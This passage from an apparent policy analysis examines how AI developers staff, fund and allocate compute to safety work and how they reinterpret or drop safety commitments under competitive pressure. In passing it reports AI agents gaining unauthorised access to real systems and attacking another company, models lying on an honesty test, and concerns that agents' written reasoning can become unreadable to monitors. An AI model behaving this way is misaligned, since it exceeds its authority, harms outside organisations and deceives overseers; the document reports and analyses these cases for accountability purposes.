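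OpenAI said it was integrating the team's remaining members into its other research teams. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over responsibility for alignment but left for Anthropic that August. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes his departure and that of Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, who left in November 2024. Both later joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Leike also went to Anthropic, where he took charge of alignment science, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Some of the team's work continued at OpenAI, but no longer in a single group with its own leaders and a public claim on resources.

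The AGI Readiness team, by contrast, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could do most human work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 because he wanted to work independently and publish more freely. He wrote that the team's economic researchers would join OpenAI's new chief economist and that its other members would go to various teams. He also wrote that he was handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a Mission Alignment team.

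OpenAI had created that team a month earlier to help employees and the public understand its mission of making AI benefit everyone. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded it too. Achiam became the company's chief futurist, and the other six or seven members moved to different groups. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said they were doing similar work in their new groups. Some projects from AGI Readiness had now lost two teams in about 16 months. Each handover may have been sensible, but every move risks leaving a project without a sponsor, and outsiders can no longer easily find out who is responsible for it.

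OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests for severe risks, also changed leaders often. In July 2024 the company moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. By April 2025 Candela had left to become an intern on a team building healthcare products. He said he wanted to return to hands-on work after years in management. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including testing and safeguards, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. That arrangement gives the advisory group a clearer role, but it also makes it hard to settle the later dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team, because the work could continue without a team of that name, and the team could keep its name after most of its work had moved elsewhere.

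Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. The team had worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups, not on the severe risks that Meta's framework later covered. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to the group running Meta's AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

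Moving safety staff into product groups can be an improvement, because they hear about a product earlier and sit near the engineers who must fix any problems. But they usually also answer to managers who control the schedule, which makes it harder for them to object to a launch. Research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly on American employers suggests judging such reorganisations by whether somebody is still responsible for the result. When OpenAI reorganised Superalignment, Schulman took over responsibility, but he left within three months.

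These cases show that a company can create a team with much publicity and remove it within a year or two without breaking any rule in its framework. They do not prove that safety work stopped.

### Staff transfers in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved large numbers of engineers to security and safety work. These transfers are more informative than most hiring, because a growing company can hire safety staff without reducing anything else, whereas a transfer takes an engineer away from a product.

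Anthropic began its first large transfer of staff in early April. The security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training new models to working on safeguards and security. The product teams stopped developing most new features.

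The moves were temporary. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. These protections remain after the engineers return to their usual work, although somebody has to maintain them.

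The 150 engineers were a little under 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. Their share must have been higher in April, when the company was smaller, perhaps as much as 6%. OpenAI transferred about a quarter of its production engineers in 2026, which could be a smaller share of its whole staff than the 150 were of Anthropic's.

In late November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would transfer more employees and delay training its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from pre-training, reinforcement learning and the teams that run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes the larger group as additional technical employees.

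If "dozens" means about 50, the two groups together make up roughly 3% of Anthropic's September workforce, or 5% of its technical staff. That is a modest share, but the second group alone is nearly as large as the entire safety staff that Glass.ai found there in March. Many of these people had been building the next generation of models, work that a developer under competitive pressure would normally be very reluctant to interrupt.

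The two sets of transfers also differed in purpose. The April transfers were mostly for security, which involves protecting a company's systems from theft and hacking and, increasingly, containing its own AI agents. Alignment is a separate problem, because a model in a very secure system can still be badly aligned. The November transfers covered alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards together, so the total does not show how many more people were working on alignment.

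Security is also easier to justify commercially than alignment. Stolen model weights could let a competitor use technology that cost billions of dollars to develop, and customers will not trust a company that leaks their data. Anthropic would have had good reason to protect its systems even without a safety framework. It said it began the April effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, not because a test result had triggered a rule. Security also has a safety benefit, since a stolen model could help criminals attack the public, and alignment has some commercial value because customers dislike models that cheat at their tasks. Still, moving staff to alignment is better evidence than moving them to security that safety itself has gained priority.

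Transfers also do not necessarily strengthen the weakest point. In late July, after most of the April teams had returned to their usual work, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside tester's system had allowed internet access by mistake. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to these incidents. The extra engineers had strengthened the systems the company was worried about, but Anthropic acknowledged that the spring effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

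The November transfers would be stronger evidence of a lasting change if the staff were still in their new jobs a year later and Anthropic had not hired others to fill their old ones. Moving staff temporarily can be the right response to a short-term problem, but if a company has to move model builders to safety work every few months, its permanent safety teams are probably too small.

### What staff can do when they object

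An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can complain to a manager or a review body, or use the anonymous channel that California requires large developers to provide. Employees can also act together, as in August 2026, when Anthropic said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. Such a letter causes little difficulty for a company whose leaders agree with it. A letter opposing a launch that the chief executive wanted would test the company more.

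Staff also have influence before they join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that other companies become much more interested once a few candidates do this. This mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and it resembles the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and he names no practice that spread this way. The pressure would also push companies to adopt practices that candidates can see, such as a published policy, before internal ones.

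Staff can threaten to leave, but how credible the threat is depends partly on money. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic employees' outstanding options were worth about $98 billion on paper in June 2026, and that employees could already exercise options worth only about half of that. An employee who resigns usually gives up unvested awards, so a recent hire may have a lot to lose. A colleague who joined early and has already sold some shares risks less by speaking out. Rising share prices can therefore make some staff more independent and others less so.

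Several well-known employees left in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as writing that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI at about the same time and warned that it was designing models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. The safety frameworks do not cover ordinary product effects of this kind.

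Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who helped lead OpenAI's safety team until September, criticised the company in The Atlantic, writing of its "unimpeded optimism". These accounts come from people who knew the work well, including two who had led it. But people who leave unhappy are more likely to publish their views than people who stay. And general descriptions of pressure do not show that a company released a model its safety staff wanted to hold back. The columnist who commissioned the Glass.ai count also found former employees who said they had rarely seen safety concerns hold back a model.

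Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted even more attention, but he was not on a safety team. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Nach schweren Vorfällen* (2026) reported his warning that AI might be able to kill people on a massive scale by the end of the decade. Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day, and by 12 September Amodei had publicly called for slower development. The resignation may have influenced when Amodei spoke, but he had other reasons to do so, including incidents that summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

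Resigning also has a drawback for the cause the employee cares about. An employee who resigns gains the freedom to speak in public but loses access to test results and any chance to argue at the next review. If the most worried people leave first, the remaining team may find it easier to approve a release. The government agency that Tilcsik studied changed because believers in the new rules stayed long enough to outnumber the old officials.

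#### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on AI safety and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its review of the attack. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others.

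In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but some training methods can make that reasoning unreadable or misleading.

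Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve this kind of monitoring. He said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

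OpenAI gave a different account, first saying that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described. In the full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It declined to discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

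The public evidence does not show who is right, and both sides have a clear interest in their own denials, the researchers of misconduct and OpenAI of retaliation. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced more leniently against staff who had caused less trouble. Testing this would require the investigation's findings and the company's records of similar cases, both of which the Safety and Security Committee could request.

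California's Senate Bill 53 may offer little protection against retaliation in a case like this. It protects staff who report to the government or to people inside the company with authority to deal with the danger, and METR is neither. A researcher whose job includes giving an outside evaluator frank information could therefore be disciplined for sharing too much, without the protection a formal complaint would bring. Clear written rules about what staff may share would reduce that risk and make it easier for a company to show that a dismissal was fair.

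Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI signed its agreement with METR in November. The effect of the dismissals on OpenAI's employees is harder to observe, because staff who have become afraid to speak are unlikely to tell a reporter so. AP quoted the researchers' warning that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". METR's evaluators under the new agreement will depend on these employees to explain what the evaluators find.

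## Computing power and money for safety work

Safety staff need chips to run the models they test. The teams that build and sell models want the same chips, and executives decide how many each team gets.

### How a developer divides its chips

The developer of Heron, the imaginary coding model, might reserve most of its chips months ahead for customers and the next training run. Research teams would then compete for the rest. If the safety team wanted to repeat its cybersecurity tests on more realistic practice networks, it might have to ask for 500 chips for a week. A product team could easily have asked the same executive for those chips.

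OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report that appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Other large technology companies have similar procedures. People close to OpenAI said that in recent months executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on large language models, or had granted too few credits to test whether an idea worked. A former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen" outside the company's main projects.

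Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still used most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product. Both sides could be right, because the research Chen described could include long-term work on language models, while many of the complaints concerned other work, such as video and image generation.

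Executives may also refuse a request for scientific reasons. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted more computing power and staff to study how a model could keep learning from new data. Leadership turned him down, and he left in January. According to people familiar with the dispute, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

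The Irish Times article is evidence about the procedure and only indirectly about safety, because it does not describe a safety team losing such a request. But a safety team that gets its chips this way depends on executives who also have to keep ChatGPT competitive. They were under considerable pressure, since Altman had declared a "code red" in December to improve ChatGPT after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

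How a company divides its chips is better evidence of its priorities than its published principles. A company can easily announce that safety comes first, and the announcement is hard to disprove. But product teams cannot use a chip while it is running a safety test, so a record of who got the chips shows which work executives chose when they could not do both. The record still needs interpreting, because safety researchers may need fewer chips than people who train large models, and a team can waste a generous allocation. Refused requests are therefore especially informative, because they show that the safety team wanted more chips than it got.

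### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to its Superalignment team's problem over the next four years. No other developer had made such a specific public promise. The team's leaders could cite the 20% figure in disputes with other teams.

In May 2024, as the team broke up, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its budget had never come close to 20%. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Leike spoke under his own name and knew what his team had received, so the shortage is well supported. The 20% claim depends more on unnamed sources.

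The promise ran for four years without a yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have given the team little at first and much more later. It still had three years left when it dissolved the team. OpenAI could also argue that alignment research in other teams counted towards the total. But a promise with no yearly minimum does not guarantee that a team will have the chips it needs in the first year.

The promise would also have become less demanding as OpenAI grew. It covered 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, not of compute acquired later, so if the company's computing power increased tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

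Promising safety research a fixed share of computing power in advance may be less wasteful than it appears, even though nobody yet knows how productive that research will be. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of a developer that divides its chips among safety research, customers and "capability research", which makes AI models more powerful. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, committing early had little downside unless the safety work also made AI models more capable. That exception could matter in practice, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it a better product too.

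### Anthropic's figure of 6%

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. The paper lists three things the public should be able to follow: the division of compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

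Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as safety's share of the compute used for "AI-driven" research and development, in which AI agents do much of the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes it as AI-driven work's share of all AI research compute, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety.

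Mint's reading is much more likely to be correct. Two other outlets agree with it, and a fourth account largely fits. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. A range that varies this way makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. Ghaffary's wording is imprecise in other respects, because the percentages apply only to research compute and the safety work included more than monitoring.

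On Mint's reading, the two figures also imply that AI agents directed at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for research, including six for safety. If agents had directed more than 50 units, the 12% of their compute that went to safety would have exceeded six units. Safety's share of the compute that agents didn't direct must also have been below 6%. One plausible reason is that this compute included the largest training runs, which use enormous numbers of chips to make a model more capable.

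#### What Anthropic counted

Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of the safety work. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. All three are recognisable parts of safety research, but the boundaries of safety work matter. An evaluation that measures how well Heron attacks computer networks could serve both the safety team, which wants to know how dangerous Heron is, and the product team, which wants to advertise its skill at security work.

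Anthropic called its estimates conservative, according to Business Today, so the true share may be higher. It also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some of the research depends more on human expertise. For example, a researcher may spend a month working out why a test gives misleading results and use hardly any chips, whereas training a slightly larger model can take thousands. Safety's share of compute could therefore be well below its share of researchers' effort.

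A single week is also a short period to measure, because a company's use of chips can change abruptly. Suppose Heron's developer uses 3,000 chips for safety and 50,000 for research as a whole, a safety share of 6%. The next week it starts a large training run, and research takes 75,000 chips. The share falls to 4%, although the safety team still has 3,000 chips. Anthropic's figure is still the most useful one any developer has published about its own safety research, because it has a stated period and a reasonably clear denominator, but it does not show whether safety's share was rising or falling.

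#### Safety as a share of all compute

Anthropic's 6% is a share of the compute used for research and development, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Converting it to a share of all compute requires an assumption about how much of the total goes to research. Safety work takes about 4% of Anthropic's total compute if research takes two-thirds, and about 2% if research takes one-third.

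Either proportion is possible. Chen's statement that foundational research takes up most of OpenAI's compute makes the higher one more plausible for that company, but Anthropic could divide its chips differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the research group estimates the compute that five leading developers use, including on rented chips, for research and for inference (running finished models). Outside estimates like these can supply the denominator for safety's share of compute, but they cannot show how much of the research concerns safety.

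Both results also assume that no safety work happens outside research and development, but a developer may run automated filters on customers' requests, which need chips for as long as the model is on sale. Suppose filters used 5% of the compute that served customers. Safety would then take about 5.7% of all compute if research took two-thirds of it, and 5.3% if research took one-third. In the second case, the filters would use more chips than all the safety research, and an outsider who looked only at the research figure would miss them.

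### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI said in 2026 that it had moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training towards safety. If that percentage refers to all of OpenAI's compute, the share moved is larger than the 2% to 4% that Anthropic's safety research used on the assumptions above. But outsiders cannot calculate how much compute safety work now receives without knowing how much it received before the move.

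OpenAI gave another figure in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system monitors the company's riskiest work and adds about 20% to the computing power that work needs. OpenAI's total computing use therefore rises by close to 20% only if the company monitors nearly everything it does.

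OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so it must either earn less or use fewer of its chips for other work. This is stronger evidence that its priorities have changed than a new principle would be, because the expense continues for as long as the system runs. The spending also protects OpenAI, which has strong commercial reasons to avoid another attack by its own agents.

#### Where the extra chips come from

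A developer can free up chips for safety work by using fewer to serve customers or to do capability research. OpenAI described compute moving away from training, which suggests that it took chips from capability research. Gan modelled the difference between these two options using a regulator that tries to reduce the total risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to any new capability.

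Taking chips from customers for safety work does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. But the company also spends longer at each level of danger, and customers get better models later. Gan found that the better source depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development ended. If they would gain a great deal, delay would do them more harm, so the developer should take the chips from customers. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research too.

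In the model's baseline, moving a large amount of compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best plan Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These numbers are poor forecasts because they depend on his assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. But the model gives a reason to ask which team lost chips when a company announces that safety has gained some.

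### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute in one week, OpenAI's 5% to 10% is an amount moved, and OpenAI's 20% is an addition to the cost of some of its work. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

Suppose Heron's developer has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for research. Its safety researchers have 3,000 of those, so the company can report that 6% of its research compute goes to safety. It then moves 5% of all its chips, or 5,000, from training to safety. It also starts monitoring its riskiest experiments, which use 10,000 chips, and the monitoring requires 20% more, or 2,000. All three percentages are accurate, but the largest describes the smallest number of chips because each is a percentage of a different total.

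The companies may also count different activities as safety work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and Mint reports that an online monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. If Anthropic left the compute for this monitoring out of its 6%, the figure excludes the kind of compute that OpenAI's 20% measures. If it was included, less of the 6% went to research on new safety methods.

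As with headcounts, comparing shares can be misleading when developers differ in size. A smaller developer could use 10% of its chips for safety work and still have fewer chips on it than a larger rival that used 3%.

### Money for safety

Companies have published even less about money. Besides chips, safety work needs money for salaries, outside evaluators, secure buildings and laboratory studies. A company could give its safety researchers plenty of chips but underfund some of these other needs, or hire excellent researchers but not give them enough chips.

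Anthropic's prospectus describes safety work as resource-intensive but does not give its cost. It puts the company's total purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion. This difference is not evidence that Anthropic spends little on safety, because securities rules require a company to disclose large contractual obligations but not to separate safety research from other research. Still, the prospectus shows investors how much Anthropic must pay its cloud suppliers but not whether its safety budget has risen or fallen.

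About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year. If all of it paid for computing power and Anthropic divided that power as it did in the July week, safety research would receive between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion. That would be a very large safety programme by the standards of most research fields, and at least 96% of the money would still go to other purposes. This estimate assumes that all chips cost the same and that the July week was typical, so it could be wrong by a wide margin.

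Critics and supporters of Anthropic cite its spending selectively. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes $500 billion in computing deals and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions that he thought showed the company's good faith, including strict filtering of biological content and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi agrees that these cost Anthropic a good deal. But giving away stock and forgoing revenue do not fund model testing or safety teams, and neither list helps an outsider work out how much the company spends on safety in a year.

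Outsiders know no more about safety budgets at Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group, whose costs are part of much larger companies' accounts.

### Which disclosures would show a trend

Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. A second figure that used the same definition would be the first real evidence of whether the number is rising or falling. Other developers would have to publish figures too before anyone could compare companies.

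*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and whether oversight and safety research are keeping up. Three of them concern resources: the number, seniority and performance of researchers; how a company distributes compute among its research activities; and compute's share of total research spending. Chan and colleagues considered all three relatively straightforward for companies to track.

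These measures would need some adaptation. The distribution of compute shows safety's share only if companies report safety as a separate activity, and the researchers noted that companies still need systems to classify how their chips are used. Compute's share of spending could be more useful if a company calculated it separately for safety and capability teams. If compute grew much faster than payroll for capability teams but not for safety teams, agents might be speeding up capability research but not safety research.

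The table lists disclosures that would help, based partly on these proposals.

| What a company could disclose | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute every quarter, with a fixed definition | Whether safety is gaining or losing priority | A large training run lowers the share even if safety teams keep all their chips |
| The amount of compute that safety work uses | Whether safety teams can run more tests | Newer chips do more work in an hour |
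| Compute for monitoring and for filtering customers' requests | How much the company's safeguards cost to run | The amount rises with the number of agents and customers |
| The number of safety researchers and the compute available to each | Whether staff have the means to do their work | Managers can move people between categories |
| Total safety spending, including salaries and outside evaluators | Whether the company pays for work that needs few chips | The total may include fraud prevention or ordinary product support |
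| Safety teams' requests for compute, and how many executives refused | Who wins when teams want the same chips | A team may stop asking once it expects a refusal |

Companies may reasonably object to publishing all of this. A rival that knew how many chips a developer was using for a training run could guess when the next model would appear. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports on how compute is distributed and its share of spending, and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would protect commercial secrets, but the totals could hide one developer cutting its safety work while the others expanded theirs.

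#### Checking the figures

Companies would also need to agree on what counts as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capability research for a different purpose, limiting the compute companies use to make models more capable. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies redescribed their projects to escape the limit, and they preferred to count doubtful cases as capability research. The same rule would suit a measure of safety work, because it would give a low estimate that a company could not easily inflate by relabelling projects.

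Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could collect the data. It would log every job its chips ran, recording the type of chip, the hours used, the model and the purpose. It would then adjust for differences in the chips' computing power, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. Companies presumably keep much of this information already, since they need to know which teams are using which chips.

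Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method is too easy to evade if a company has a strong reason to cheat, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to confirm that a developer had cut capability research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, as in their hypothetical example. But if the error is six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the share that Anthropic's safety research probably receives. An auditor would need to check the safety category more precisely, perhaps by examining a sample of its jobs individually.

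Anthropic says the independent evaluators it plans to embed will monitor measurements like these. To verify the 6%, they would need to see records of individual jobs and ask the researchers who ran them what each job was for. If they could also see the requests that executives turned down, they could find out whether safety teams had wanted more than they got.

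## What happens when safety rules delay a product

Even if a company runs every test and gives its testers enough chips, the results can threaten a launch date. The company can then accept the delay, rewrite the rule, or decide that the rule does not cover the model. AI developers have done all three since 2023. To judge each case, outsiders need to know what the framework required, what the company did, what it gave up, and what prompted the decision.

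### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. The policy defined ASL-3, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. Otherwise it could have reached ASL-3 without having decided what would make it stop at ASL-4.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which its tests suggested might help a novice make a biological weapon. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic could not rule this out and so applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection for the model's weights. But Anthropic had not defined the next level, ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to do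 so. The promise covered both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the level. The policy in force in May 2025 had only general thresholds.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed the levels into sets of safeguards. The company also pointed out that its board must approve such changes. Anthropic did not mention in its main version history that it had removed the promise, but it did show the removal in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

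Anthropic revised the policy seven months before the launch, so it did not abandon the promise just before the release. It also accepted the continuing cost of the ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that Opus 4 required them. Writing the missing tests would probably have been cheaper, but it could have delayed the launch if they were not ready. Without those tests, outsiders had little basis for checking Anthropic's statement that it had "ruled out" a need for ASL-4 safeguards.

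### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a less careful rival releases a comparably dangerous model, provided that OpenAI announces the change.

Suppose the framework for Heron, the imaginary coding model, requires filters that block 95% of requests for help with an attack, but Heron's filters block only 80%. Without an exception, the developer would have to delay the launch. If a competitor then released a similar model whose filters blocked 60%, a clause like OpenAI's would let Heron's developer lower its requirement to 80% and launch at once, even though Heron would be no less dangerous than before.

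The argument for the clause is that attackers could use the competitor's model anyway, so delaying Heron would cost the company sales and protect few people. This is reasonable if the two models are interchangeable. But an attacker who fails with one model can try the other, and the competitor might later fix its filters or withdraw its model. Stelling and colleagues' warning also applies, because once Heron launches with weaker filters, a third developer can cite both models.

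The clause is better than a quiet revision because OpenAI must announce the change, so outsiders would at least know when it had used the clause. However, a company does not have to announce an exception if it can argue that the original rule did not apply.

### Rules that companies interpreted narrowly

OpenAI made that kind of argument in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

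Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear. No outside body could settle the question before the launch, so OpenAI released the model under its own interpretation. In July OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to, the kind of harm these safeguards are meant to prevent. There is no public evidence that applying them in February would have prevented the attack.

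Google faced a similar question that month. It had committed to running new tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated its Deep Think system. The updated system scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update. If so, customers had used the new model for seven days before Google published any assessment of it. The evidence covers only what Google published, so Google may still have tested the model properly.

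The xAI case is easier to judge because the rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. xAI may have worked to reduce the lying until the model passed, which was the purpose of the rule, or it may have trained the model to do well on that particular test.

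### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy that month. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky's reason instead concerned the quality of the tests. He argued that the threat of a pause had put pressure on the people judging the results, and that staff can report a dangerous ability more honestly if the consequence is less drastic. The argument is strong because frameworks leave so much to judgement. But it is at least as strong an argument for having outsiders judge the results, which would have relieved the pressure without removing the pause.

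Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would "easily" discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher thinks the old requirements were sound but failed because they bound only Anthropic, and she sees competition as a reason for binding rules that companies do not write themselves. Kaplan largely agrees with her about what went wrong but treats competition as a reason to relax the company's rule.

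The timing supports the critics. By then most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research were no longer useful, so it was becoming harder to show that a model fell short of a threshold, just as the pledge would have made reaching one very expensive. The timing also fits Karnofsky's account, because the pressure on testers would have been greatest then. Either way, the company changed the old rule before it forced a pause.

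### Why companies delay

Companies have also kept to their safety plans and accepted delays. A delay can have several causes at once, and the company usually gives only the most flattering one. The table lists evidence that can help to distinguish these causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework threshold | The company cites an existing rule and a test result that triggered it | The company invents the standard when it decides on the delay |
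| An incident | The delay follows soon afterwards, and staff use the time to fix the weakness that caused it | The company had planned the delay before the incident |
| Government pressure | Officials had opened an investigation or asked for a delay | Officials wanted the company to go faster |
| Staff pressure | Researchers objected while leaders still meant to go ahead | Leaders already wanted to slow down |
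| Commercial interest | The delay costs few sales, protects valuable property or hides a technical fault | Competitors win customers in the meantime |

#### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos

A threshold in Anthropic's safety framework best explains why the company briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Time reported a year later that Anthropic had held the model back for ten days because a trial suggested it could help terrorists make biological weapons. Under the policy at the time, crossing that threshold would have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic used the ten days to check the result, decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and released it.

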